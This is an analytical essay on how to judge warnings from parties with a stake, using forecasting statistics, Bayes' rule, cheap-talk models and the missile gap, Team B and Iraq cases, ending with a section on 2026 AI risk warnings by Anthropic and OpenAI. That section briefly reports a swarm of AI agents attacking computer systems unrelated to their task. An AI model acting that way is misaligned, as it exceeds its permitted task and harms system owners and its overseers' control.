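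*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) tried the approach on 108 professional forecasters of US economic growth, each with at least 20 forecasts. Ninety of them had predicted too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes that predicting too much growth is as bad as predicting too little, rejected rationality for 29 forecasters, when chance alone would produce about five rejections. When the test allowed one error to be worse than the other, the rejections fell to about the number expected by chance.

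This required only a modest difference in how the forecasters weighed the two kinds of error. Most of the estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.4 the loss from predicting too much growth is one and a half times the loss from predicting too little by the same amount. (These estimates let the loss grow with the square of the error, so α is no longer just a share of outcomes, but the ratio has the same meaning.) Elliott and colleagues warn that with so few forecasts per person, the test could easily miss poor reasoning. A standard test can miss even a large bias if unequal losses happen to offset it.

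The number α measures how strongly a forecaster leans toward overestimating, but not why. If the director who wanted satellites and the director who feared an inquiry each overestimated 90% of the time, both would have an α of 0.9. More forecasts from the same two people would only make the estimates of α more precise. To separate the motives, a researcher has to compare forecasters with different stakes, or one forecaster's record on subjects where the stakes differ.

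Elliott and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, using another survey that lists each forecaster's employer. It covered six academics, 12 industry forecasters and 15 bankers. They expected academics to have less reason to skew their forecasts, and the academics' estimates of α were closer to 0.5. They also tested whether each forecaster was rational and treated over- and underprediction as equally bad. They rejected that hypothesis for none of the academics, one of the industry forecasters and six of the bankers. They call this "by no means conclusive" because the sample is small, but the design is right. For intelligence estimates, it would mean computing α for the Air Force and the Navy on the same Soviet weapons, and then for each service on weapons that the other would receive funding to counter.

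Forecast errors are also not independent when they rest on the same poor information. Suppose an unbiased analyst makes ten forecasts, each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least nine will be too high only about 1% of the time. If all ten forecasts depend on a single blurred photograph of a factory, they will be too high or too low together, and the chance that all ten are too high is about one half. Ten such forecasts are therefore hardly better evidence of a motive than one.

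This problem affects nearly every record of threat estimates. Of the 17 Soviet weapons in the CIA's 1989 review, ten arrived later than predicted and one arrived earlier. Treating lateness as an overestimate and ignoring the six that were on time gives an α of 10/11, or about 0.91, and a ratio of costs of 10. Much of this apparently strong lean probably came from the assumption that Soviet spending on weapons was still growing. Kaufmann traces at least two of the major claims about Iraq, the aluminum tubes and the mobile germ laboratories, to defectors. Many of the defectors' stories reached Washington through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown and that the US government was paying for intelligence. Counting each of these stories as a separate error would count the exiles' motive several times and attribute it to the analysts.

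### Private and public estimates

A warner who knowingly exaggerates privately believes a lower figure than the one he gives the public. Finding that lower figure in a letter, a draft or a diary is the best proof that he did not believe what he said, but it does not show why he said it. A director who wants a bigger budget and one who fears blame might both expect 50 missiles and report 200. To tell them apart, we need a reason recorded alongside the private figure. In the Vietnam dispute, General Abrams's message was useful because he explained that a higher count would spoil the image of success his command had given the press.

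Such explanations are rare and often anonymous. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed official who told ABC News after the invasion of Iraq that the administration had not lied about the weapons, and that it was "just a matter of emphasis". An intelligence official who supported the war said that Iraq's old ties to terrorism did not resonate enough and that "you needed something that inspired fear". Both remarks are more consistent with selling a policy than with fearing an inquiry, though neither official admitted that anyone thought the danger was small.

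When no private record exists, a person's earlier statements may substitute for one. Condoleezza Rice wrote in 2000, before joining the administration, that if Iraq acquired weapons of mass destruction they would be "unusable", because using them would bring its destruction. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was confident that Iraq could be contained. Kenneth Pollack, whose 2002 book persuaded many moderates and liberals to support an invasion, had written three years earlier that there was no better alternative to containment. All three later argued that the danger was too great to live with. Kaufmann found little in Saddam's conduct to justify the change. But the September 11 attacks came in between, and people can honestly become more frightened after an attack, so the change is weak evidence that they were hiding what they thought.

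Comparing private and public estimates cannot detect motivated belief. The director with the convenient belief reports 200 missiles, tells his deputy 200 and writes 200 in his diary. Benjamin Friedman, in his Cato Institute chapter, suggests that new political leaders repeat exaggerated threats either because it seems politically safe or because they have come to believe them. Private papers would expose only the leaders who repeat them for safety. Matching private and public estimates are good evidence that an official is sincere, but they do not show that he would have kept the belief if it had been inconvenient.

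Motivated belief can still show in how an agency checks its evidence. Suppose analysts read 50 photographs as suggesting few missiles and 50 as suggesting many, and misread ten in each group. They recheck only the reassuring photographs, find the ten mistakes and move those photographs to the alarming group. The count is now 60 alarming to 40 reassuring, although every correction was accurate and nobody lied. A log of which photographs the agency rechecked would therefore be better evidence of motivated belief than its director's diary.

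Even the log would not show which interest was at work, because fear of blame can shape sincere beliefs as easily as concern for a budget can. A director who has spent years dreading an inquiry may recheck photographs in the same lopsided way and end up just as sincere. To tell the two motives apart in sincere warners, one has to look at what they chose to warn about and how they behaved when circumstances changed.

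### What a warner leaves out

Fear of blame should produce warnings about every disaster an inquiry might examine, while someone selling a remedy has reason to mention only the dangers it would address.

By this test the Bush administration's warnings look selective. Kaufmann points out that dozens of countries had chemical or biological weapons or could quickly have developed them, and that Syria, Iran and Yemen gave terrorists far more practical support than Iraq did. A South African germ weapons specialist admitted in 1999 that he had approached Libya, Iran, Syria, Egypt, Israel and North Korea. An official who mainly feared being blamed for a terrorist germ attack would have had many countries to worry about. Bush did name Iran and North Korea alongside Iraq in his 2002 State of the Union address, but the public campaign that autumn was about Iraq, the country he wanted to invade.

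Looking at warnings about the remedy as well makes the test sharper. A person who fears blame should fear it for a failed war as much as for a missed weapon. Administration officials assumed the worst about the threat, but according to Kaufmann they said that the occupation of Iraq would be short and cheap and would leave a friendly democracy behind. The CIA, by contrast, warned that al-Qaeda might "capitalize on the chaos" of a war in Iraq to attack American troops. Analysts who worried about both Iraq's weapons and the consequences of invading look cautious or afraid of blame, while officials who worried only about the weapons look as if they had a policy to sell, though they may have sincerely believed that the threat was grave and that the war would go well.

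A narrow set of warnings is not always a sign of self-interest. A volcano observatory says little about floods, and nobody would blame it for missing one. Team B wrote only about Soviet strength because that was the question it was given. A fair comparison covers only dangers within the warner's job, and includes both those that call for the warner's own remedy and those that call for someone else's.

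### Hedged and confident warnings

People who warn because they fear blame are likely to hedge, while people who warn to promote a policy are likely to sound confident, because qualifications make it harder to win a vote.

In September 2002 a Defense Intelligence Agency report said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons. That month President Bush stated as fact that Iraq possessed them. In February 2003, when Powell needed support for a war, he confidently told the UN Security Council that Iraq was harboring Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whom he called a collaborator of Osama bin Laden, and that Baghdad had an agent at the top of Ansar al-Islam, a mainly Kurdish Islamist group. A senior US official later admitted that nobody knew whether this agent had any influence or was just an informer. In January 2004, when the war had been won and Powell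 was facing blame for the claims, he hedged. He said that he had seen no "smoking-gun, concrete evidence" of a connection with al-Qaeda, but that it had been prudent to consider the possibility.

But hedging can also help a politician sell a threat. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes John F. Kennedy as saying that he wanted to avoid "the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers" about the missile gap. A candidate who gives no number can't be caught with a wrong one, and his audience may imagine something worse than any figure he could have defended. The director who wanted satellites also used a hedge, the word "could", when he willingly signed the sentence "The rival could have 200 missiles."

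Hedging or confidence alone is weak evidence of motive, because committees also hedge when their members disagree, and some people are simply overconfident. It is therefore most useful to compare two versions of the same warning, such as an agency's secret estimate and the public paper drawn from it. If the public version leaves out qualifications, whoever removed them was probably trying to persuade its readers.

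### When contrary evidence arrives

An honest analyst who was mistaken should change her estimate when better evidence arrives. A warner who fears blame should wait until the evidence is strong enough to defend a lower estimate to an inquiry. Someone selling a remedy has reason to keep the remedy and look for another threat to justify it. A person with a motivated belief will tend to reinterpret the evidence.

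In 1958 and 1959 the Soviets stopped testing their ICBM for a long stretch. Garthoff reports that the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly took the pause as a sign of technical problems. The Air Force concluded that the Soviets had no problems and were already deploying the missile. The Air Force's reading was possible, but it meant that both tests and a lack of tests would count as evidence of more missiles.

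Predicted dates are also useful evidence, because a forecast can be checked once its date passes. According to Garthoff, US estimates of Soviet capabilities between 1946 and 1952 usually placed the danger of an attack a year and a half to two years ahead, and kept moving the date later. In November 1950 the agencies thought that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952. But in January 1952 they judged, with many qualifications, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a global war that year. Cautious people should behave roughly this way when a danger does not materialize.

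In December 1960 Air Force intelligence announced that the United States was entering "a very critical twenty-four month period" in which Moscow might feel strong enough to demand that Washington back down or fight. The Cuban missile crisis came within those 24 months, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness, and Moscow backed down. The Air Force did not change its view of Soviet aims.

A falling estimate does not show that the earlier figure was dishonest. Suppose an analyst thinks 50 missiles is the most likely number, with a one in ten chance of more than 200, and reports 200 as her worst-case estimate. Better photographs then rule out missiles in most of the country. She still thinks 50 is most likely, but the number with a one in ten chance of being exceeded is now 80, so her worst-case estimate falls to 80. If someone leans towards the worst case out of caution or fear, their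 figures should therefore usually fall as the uncertainty shrinks. The CIA's estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961 did fall. The Air Force's rose slightly in August 1960, even though that spring's search for launch sites had confirmed nothing new. That rise fits a motivated belief or a budget motive better than caution.

The test can mislead because officials sometimes have good reason to doubt contrary evidence. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and a germ laboratory is easy to hide. But uranium enrichment plants are large and cannot be moved, and by 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency called the chance that Iraq had undetected ones "remote". Officials who dismissed the inspectors' findings in 2003 therefore had a better excuse on biological weapons than on nuclear weapons. They had no good excuse for relying on the story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. Kaufmann notes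 that one of the documents behind it bore the name of a minister who had been out of power for eleven years.

### When budgets or blame rules change

The most convincing test would be an experiment that changed what a warner stood to gain or lose but kept the evidence about the threat the same. A rise in warnings after a legislature tied an agency's budget to the threat would probably be due to the budget, while a rise after a new law made officials answer for every miss would probably be due to fear of blame. Real events rarely meet these conditions, but the change in tornado warnings after 2011 came close, because forecasters came under criticism while their skill stayed about the same.

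The two motives should also lead to different reactions when a threat fades. Someone who warns for fear of blame can warn less as a disaster becomes less likely. Benjamin Friedman argues that organizations whose funding depends on a threat may instead hype it more, because its disappearance would endanger them. Researchers could test this by tracking an agency's warnings in the years after a threat declines but before the agency's budget does.

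The two motives are usually hard to separate because evidence, budgets and blame change together. In *National security panics*, Cramer identifies three times in the twentieth century when exaggerated threats panicked the American public, with peaks in 1950, 1960 and 1980. The Korean War began in 1950, Sputnik was still a fresh memory in 1960, and the Soviets had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Each shock supplied real evidence of danger, loosened budgets and made officials afraid of missing the next one. These shocks make it harder to attribute the 1960 and 1980 peaks to politicians seeking votes, even though both were presidential election years.

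The Soviet estimates changed in a similar way. In 1973 William Colby abolished the CIA office that had drafted the national estimates, and Garthoff writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency then played a larger part. The long series of overestimates began the following year. The military's interests could explain them, but so could fear of another underestimate, because Albert Wohlstetter publicly criticized the agencies in 1974 for having underestimated Soviet missiles.

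Kaufmann notes that the CIA's annual reports to Congress from 1997 to 2000 either left out Iraq's nuclear program or described it as "low-level theoretical R&D". The report for 2001 was the first to say that Iraq might be trying to acquire nuclear materials. That year the United States got a new president who wanted Saddam gone, suffered the worst terrorist attack in its history, and learned that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes. A policy motive, fear of blame, and honest reasoning from new evidence would all have changed the report in the same direction.

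### The tests applied to the three cases

The table below applies the tests to the missile gap, Team B and Iraq. Adding up the rows would be misleading because a single fact can appear in several of them. For example, the Air Force's certainty about Soviet aims affected its figures, its tone and its response to new evidence. "Missing" means the known record has no good evidence either way.

| Test | Missile gap | Team B | Iraq |
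|---|---|---|---|
| Do errors follow the stake? | Partly. The Air Force was highest and the Army and Navy lowest, but the State Department was nearly as high with no missile budget | They follow the organizers' policy aims. Most members had no budget to gain | Yes for officials, who went furthest beyond the evidence on al-Qaeda. Unclear for analysts |
| Do private estimates match public ones? | Missing for the Air Force. The CIA knew that its evidence could support a lower figure | Yes, in the minutes | Officials knew of doubts they left out. What they privately believed is missing |
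| Do warnings cover every blameworthy danger? | Not for the Air Force, which underestimated medium bombers | Not a fair test, because the panel had one assigned question | Not for officials, who played down the risks of war. The CIA warned about both |
| Are they hedged or confident? | The joint estimates were hedged. The Air Force's dissents were confident | Mostly confident | The secret estimate had caveats that officials left out in public |
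| What happened when contrary evidence arrived? | The CIA cut its figure. The Air Force dissented | Pipes explained it away | Officials repeated rejected claims. British analysts did not reconsider |
| What happened when budgets or blame changed? | Missing. Sputnik changed the evidence, the budgets and the blame together | Missing. The panel dissolved within months | Missing. The attacks of 2001 changed both the policy and the blame |
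| What does α show? | Little. The errors shared the same gaps in the photographs | Little. There were few forecasts, and they shared one view of Soviet aims | Missing. There was one war and no series of forecasts |
| Are Kaufmann's signs present? | A double standard, in the Air Force | A double standard, on missing evidence | All four among officials, according to Kaufmann |

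## How much should one believe a warning from an interested party?

People usually have to decide how far to believe a warning before anyone has established why the source gave it. They most need to know how often the source warns when a threat is real and how often it warns when there is none. The source's motive matters because it changes those two rates.

A bad motive doesn't make a warning false. A man who sells burglar alarms may be right that there are burglars in the area. But he would probably say so in a safe neighborhood too, so a householder learns very little from his warning.

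### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose that one in ten possible threats of some kind is real, so a listener starts at 10%. In 1,000 such cases, 100 threats are real and 900 are not. A careful source with nothing at stake warns about 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others, which makes 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. A listener who hears one of these 170 warnings should put the chance of a real threat at 80/170, or 47%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

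chance after a warning = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

If 100 of 1,000 possible threats are real, a source that fears blame might warn about 95% of the real threats and 60% of the others. Of its 635 warnings, 95 would be correct, so a warning raises the chance that a threat is real from 10% to about 15%. If a source always warns, perhaps because its budget depends on alarm, its warning leaves the chance at 10%.

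| Source | Warns if the threat is real | Warns if it is not | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no stake | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Fears blame | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never silent |
| Warns against its own interest | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |

A warning should not lower the listener's estimate of the threat's probability below 10%, even if the source always warns. It would be evidence of safety only if the source warned more often about unreal threats than about real ones, and few sources do that. Pipes was therefore right that critics could not refute Team B by pointing to its motives. They could only say that its warning was weak evidence, and then look at the Soviet weapons themselves.

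The source that fears blame is more useful when it says nothing. It stays silent in 365 of the 1,000 cases, and only five of those threats are real, so its silence lowers the chance of a real threat to about 1.4%. A listener who has learned to ignore its warnings should still take its silence into account.

A warning can be worth acting on even if it leaves the probability of the threat at only 15%. If a miss would do society nine times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of the warning threshold, any probability above 10% justifies a response.

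The two rates are hard to estimate. Weather services have thousands of warnings to count, but nobody has a comparable record for surprise attacks. A listener also may not know which kind of source is speaking. Suppose a new agency is equally likely to be the careful source or the one that fears blame. After its first warning, the chance of a real threat is 22%, much closer to the 15% for the source that fears blame than to the 47% for the careful one. The source that fears blame gives far more warnings, so a warning from an unknown agency probably came from that kind.

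### Warnings against interest

Some sources are harmed when their warnings are believed, so they warn reluctantly. Suppose such a source warns about only half of the real threats but gives false warnings in just 2% of the other cases. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them real threats, it gives 68 warnings, 50 of them correct, so a warning raises the chance of a real threat from 10% to about 74%. This source misses more threats than the careful one does, but its warnings deserve more belief. General McChristian's high count of irregulars in Vietnam was such a warning, since his own command wanted to show that it was winning.

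The listener has to identify the speaker's interest correctly. A chemical company may gain from warning about its best-selling solvent if it owns the patent on the replacement, even though the warning seems to go against its interest. An official whose warning embarrasses his agency may be hoping for a job with its critics.

Someone else may also have picked the reluctant witness. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models a policymaker who needs a doubtful parliament to approve a project. She does better to consult an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's than hers are, because parliament will find him more convincing. She consults only one adviser in the model. If a government could quietly ask ten reluctant experts and present whichever one warned, it would find at least one false alarm in 18% of the cases where there was no threat, assuming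 the experts err independently. The chance of a real threat after such a warning would be 38%, about half what it would be if the expert had come forward alone.

### An expert with a known bias

So far we have assumed that sources have fixed habits, but a source that wants something will adapt to how people interpret its warnings. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the source and its audience each take the other's reasoning into account.

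In the standard example, the expert knows the truth, a number that the listener thinks is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the truth, while the expert wants one higher by a fixed bias, b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they wanted. In one interpretation, suggested in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the truth is the severity of a military threat and the action is the amount a government spends on it.

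Let 1 stand for 200 missiles and let b be 0.1, so the agency director wants the legislature to prepare for 20 more missiles than the rival has. If the legislature believed her exact figures, she would report 70 when there were 50. The legislature would then learn to subtract 20, she would start adding 40, and soon her figures would mean nothing.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose she says only whether the truth is below or above some cutoff, c. The legislature prepares for the middle of the range she names, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. When the truth is exactly c, she must be indifferent between the two reports, or she would misreport cases close to the cutoff. She wants c + b, so this has to lie halfway between the legislature's two possible actions:

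c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

which rearranges to

c = ½ − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, or 60 missiles, and the two messages are "fewer than 60" and "more than 60." The legislature prepares for 30 missiles in the first case and 130 in the second. If the rival has 50 missiles, the director would like the legislature to prepare for 70. Since 30 is closer to 70 than 130 is, she truthfully reports "fewer than 60."

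A third message would not fit. By the same reasoning, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, so three ranges would take up more than 1.2. A bias of only 0.02 leaves room for five messages, with cutoffs at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. When the bias reaches 0.25, or 50 missiles, the cutoff falls to zero and the expert can convey nothing.

The director gains nothing on average from her wish to exaggerate. The legislature prepares for 30 missiles in 30% of cases and for 130 in 70%, which averages to 100, the true average. But both sides lose precision. Her two messages remove 63% of the legislature's expected loss, whereas an exact and believable report would remove all of it. She would also be better off if she could make the legislature believe an exact report. Her reassuring message is more precise than her alarming one, covering a range of 60 missiles rather than 140.

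All of this assumes that the listener knows the bias. If the legislature believed a biased director was honest, she would get her extra 20 missiles every time. If it suspected an honest director of a large bias, it would throw away good information. The tests of motive applied to the missile gap, Team B and Iraq left many questions about motive unanswered, so real listeners will often make one of these mistakes.

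The other assumptions matter less, though they limit where the model applies. They are that the expert knows the truth exactly, makes a single report, and faces no penalty for lying. In *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT course slides, a second round of conversation improves on the two-message outcome when the bias is 0.1. Wolitzky also points out that the listener can always ignore the expert, who then has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel argued only informally that people would settle on the most informative outcome.

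The model fits the director who wants satellites better than the one who fears an inquiry, because she cares about what the legislature does. The director who fears an inquiry is concerned with how his report will look if 200 missiles turn up, and he may not care how many satellites anyone buys.

Bias does less damage when the expert can compare several things. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from his praise, but he can believably say which good is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an agency that would get the same budget for countering either of two threats could honestly say which is worse, even if nobody should trust its account of how bad they both are.

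### When a biased adviser is worth having

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may benefit from seeking advice biased toward his own view. He did not assume that such advice was cheaper or had any value in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who favors a policy recommends against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have told him. Myers thinks this information is especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

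The sources in the table show how this can happen. Suppose a president would act against a threat at any probability above 2%. If he puts it at 10% before hearing from either source, he already plans to act, so a warning changes nothing, and he needs to know when he can safely hold back. Silence from the careful source lowers the probability only to 2.4%, so he acts whether or not that source warns him. Silence from the source that fears blame lowers it to 1.4%, and he decides not to act.

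If a president acts only when he is more than 60% confident that a threat is real, an adviser who is reluctant to warn is more useful to him than a careful one. The reluctant adviser's warning raises his confidence to 74%, while the careful adviser's raises it to only 47%.

An adviser can also be too biased to be useful. Letterie and Swank find that a policymaker who favors a project will ignore an adviser who is strongly against it, because he would object to almost anything. In their basic model, the best adviser favors the project exactly as much as she does. An adviser so loyal that he never objects is as useless as the source that always warns.

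### Discounting, checking and making the warner pay

The simplest response to an interested party is to discount what it says. This works well when the bias is steady and doesn't react to the listener. If a director sincerely believes there are 200 missiles and his past estimates have been four times the true number, the legislature can divide by four, and he will go on reporting what he believes. But a director who wants satellites will notice the discount and multiply her next figure by four. Discounting also can't recover information that a source has stopped conveying. A listener who knows that an agency warns about everything can ignore it, but still won't know which warnings are true.

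Outside checks are the best response to someone who knowingly exaggerates for money or a policy, and they also help with honest mistakes. Most agencies concluded from satellite photographs that there was no missile gap, and no one had to settle what the Air Force believed. The checker must have access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. Checks work less well on questions about intentions, because there may be no visible evidence of them.

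Even a partial check on what an interested party says can reveal a lot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford and Sobel approach with models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Suppose the legislature knows that the director has clear photographs of ten sites, and she shows it only the three with missiles. Since she wants alarm, she would have shown any others with missiles, so the legislature can conclude that the remaining seven have none. This works only if the legislature knows how many photographs she has. A rule that agencies must list the evidence they hold, including what they leave out of a report, would therefore do more good than a rule against lying.

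A legislature can also ask the warner to risk something. As the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains, any job applicant can say that she is good, but a degree is more convincing because getting one is harder for some people than for others. Suppose the satellites are worth 10 to the agency, and the legislature offers them on the condition that the agency gives up other programs worth 30 if photographs later show fewer than 100 missiles. The director gains from accepting only if she thinks the chance of at least 100 missiles is above two thirds, so a director who privately expects 50 will refuse.

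This commitment tests only whether the warner believes the claim, so it doesn't guard against motivated belief. The director who has convinced himself that there are 200 missiles will accept at once. The commitment also works only for claims that something is likely. An honest director who sees a one in ten chance of a disaster would have to decline, even though her warning might be worth hearing. If a director warns too readily because he fears blame, a penalty for false alarms will raise his threshold, but too large a penalty will keep him quiet about real threats.

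An analyst who overwarns to avoid blame needs a different kind of accountability. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish accountability for outcomes from accountability for process, meaning how analysts reach their conclusions. Standards that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 mostly concern process, such as describing the quality of sources and separating evidence from assumption. An analyst who knows that an inquiry will examine his reasoning has less need to protect himself by warning about everything.

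Process accountability can turn into rituals for deflecting critics, and people can game outcome accountability. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, shifted the timing of shipments to produce the rise. Analysts could similarly improve their scores by adding easy forecasts to their record. For blame-driven overwarning, it seems best to combine the two by scoring analysts' probabilities over many forecasts and, when a disaster occurs, asking whether their reasoning was sound at the time.

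### Giving the evidence to a second team

Competitive analysis is most useful against motivated belief. Penalties don't prevent such belief, and looking for private doubts doesn't reveal it, because the believer has no doubts. A second team can notice that the first rechecked only the reassuring photographs. But both teams work from the same evidence, so they may well make the same mistake if the photographs are misleading.

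A second team asked to assess a warning should be biased in the opposite direction from the first. *A Model of Expertise* (2001) extends the problem of the biased expert to two experts consulted in turn. It finds that consulting the second never helps when both are biased in the same direction but always helps when their biases are opposed, in which case a debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

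Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a listener consults both the source that fears blame and the one that hates to warn, and that their errors are independent. The chance of a real threat rises from 10% to 81% if both warn, and falls to 0.7% if both are silent. If only the source that fears blame warns, the chance barely changes, to 8%. This is the usual case when the two disagree. Two teams with the same photographs would not be independent, so their agreement should count for less.

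A team chosen for its views adds a bias of its own. Suppose an organizer picks people who would call a threat underrated in 95% of the cases where it is, and in 90% of the cases where it isn't. If they report that a threat is underrated, a listener who thought there was a 10% chance of that should raise the estimate only to 10.5%. Team B's organizers chose the panel on Soviet aims for its members' views. The agencies were already overestimating Soviet modernization, so on that subject the exercise came closer to hiring a second expert with the same bias. An alarmed panel would have been a sensible counterweight if the agencies had been complacent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also found that the exercise had wrongly cast the agencies as doves, when their analysts held a broad range of views.

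The committee still wanted outside critiques to continue, by "broadly representative" groups under closer supervision. A representative panel avoids starting from a fixed conclusion, but it may hide its disagreements in a compromise. Two opposing teams keep the disagreements visible, but they need a judge who can follow the argument. The subject also matters. In 1976, the technical exchanges were the ones that worked. The panel on Soviet aims spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the current one.

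Adding an adviser can make an existing one less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) finds that a leader may do better to drop a loyal but less informed adviser so that a better informed and more biased one stays truthful. So adding a second team doesn't always help. Before appointing one, an organizer could ask its members what evidence would lead them to side with the first team. If they can't name any, the organizer will learn almost nothing from their disagreement.

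## Do AI risk warnings from interested parties inflate the threat?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, warned that their own technology was becoming dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics accused them of using the warnings to impress investors, change the subject or get rules that suited them.

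### The dispute in autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

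Amodei wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. Under his plan, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

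*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably to the first essay. By contrast, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

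On October 5 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno noted investors were discussing a value of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, about 42 times its revenue. He cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Moreno also wrote that Amodei himself had given a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Three weeks later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

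The accusation goes back at least to March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing more powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied within days that the letter added to the hype about AI and ignored harms that companies were already causing. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that large technology companies were promoting fear of extinction to bring in rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun had a stake too, since Meta was giving its models away and such rules might have stopped that.

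### What the companies might gain

Warnings about AI risk could work as advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that companies hoping to be worth a trillion dollars need investors to think their products are enormously powerful, and that warning that a technology could end civilization makes it sound powerful. He says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and he accepts that the risks may be real. His argument would hold even if every warning were accurate, so it isn't an accusation of threat inflation.

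Moreno assumed the opposite effect, that talk of extinction should put investors off. He could not understand how Amodei could say AI might lead to Americans' extinction and still ask them to invest their savings in it. If Moreno is right, Amodei was warning against his own interest, and we have more reason to believe him. Neither Moreno nor Serazio shows how investors react.

The prospectus is better evidence, because in it Anthropic had to address investors directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". Mowshowitz is a blogger who is very worried about AI, so he would notice. If Anthropic's leaders thought that danger sold shares, the prospectus was an obvious place to emphasize it. Lawyers prefer a prospectus to sound dull, though, and a company could advertise through its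 chief executive's essays instead. Still, Anthropic's milder language to investors counts somewhat against the theory that its warnings are advertising.

The prospectus, however, raises another problem for Amodei. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had written that companies must pursue such self-improvement very carefully, "if at all".

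A second alleged motive is distraction. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies were talking about existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. The story also lists data centers' environmental impact, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking among the subjects companies would rather avoid.

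Hacking is a poor example of a risk that Amodei might be distracting the public from, because he built much of his argument on a hacking incident and admitted that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. He also named economic disruption among the main risks. But his opening list of risks omits surveillance, weapons and data centers. One would expect that omission from someone trying to distract the public, and also from someone who thinks losing control of AI would be worse.

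The third alleged motive is to win rules that shut out competitors. If a law required every AI developer to pay for a $50 million audit, Anthropic would spend about 0.3% of its $16.8 billion revenue for the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million a quarter would spend half of its revenue for that quarter. Altman's and Musk's support suggests that they did not expect the proposals to favor Anthropic over their own companies, but the proposals could still shut out start-ups.

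A limit on the pace of progress would affect competition differently, by making it harder to overtake the leader. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei himself described one benefit of coordinated pacing as letting the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the same essay he said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, and a pause would have kept it there. His position on slowing down has matched both the evidence he cites and his company's place in the race, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

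Karpf objects to letting the leading companies police themselves, whether or not Amodei's fear is sincere. His objection is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

### Were they worried before they had companies?

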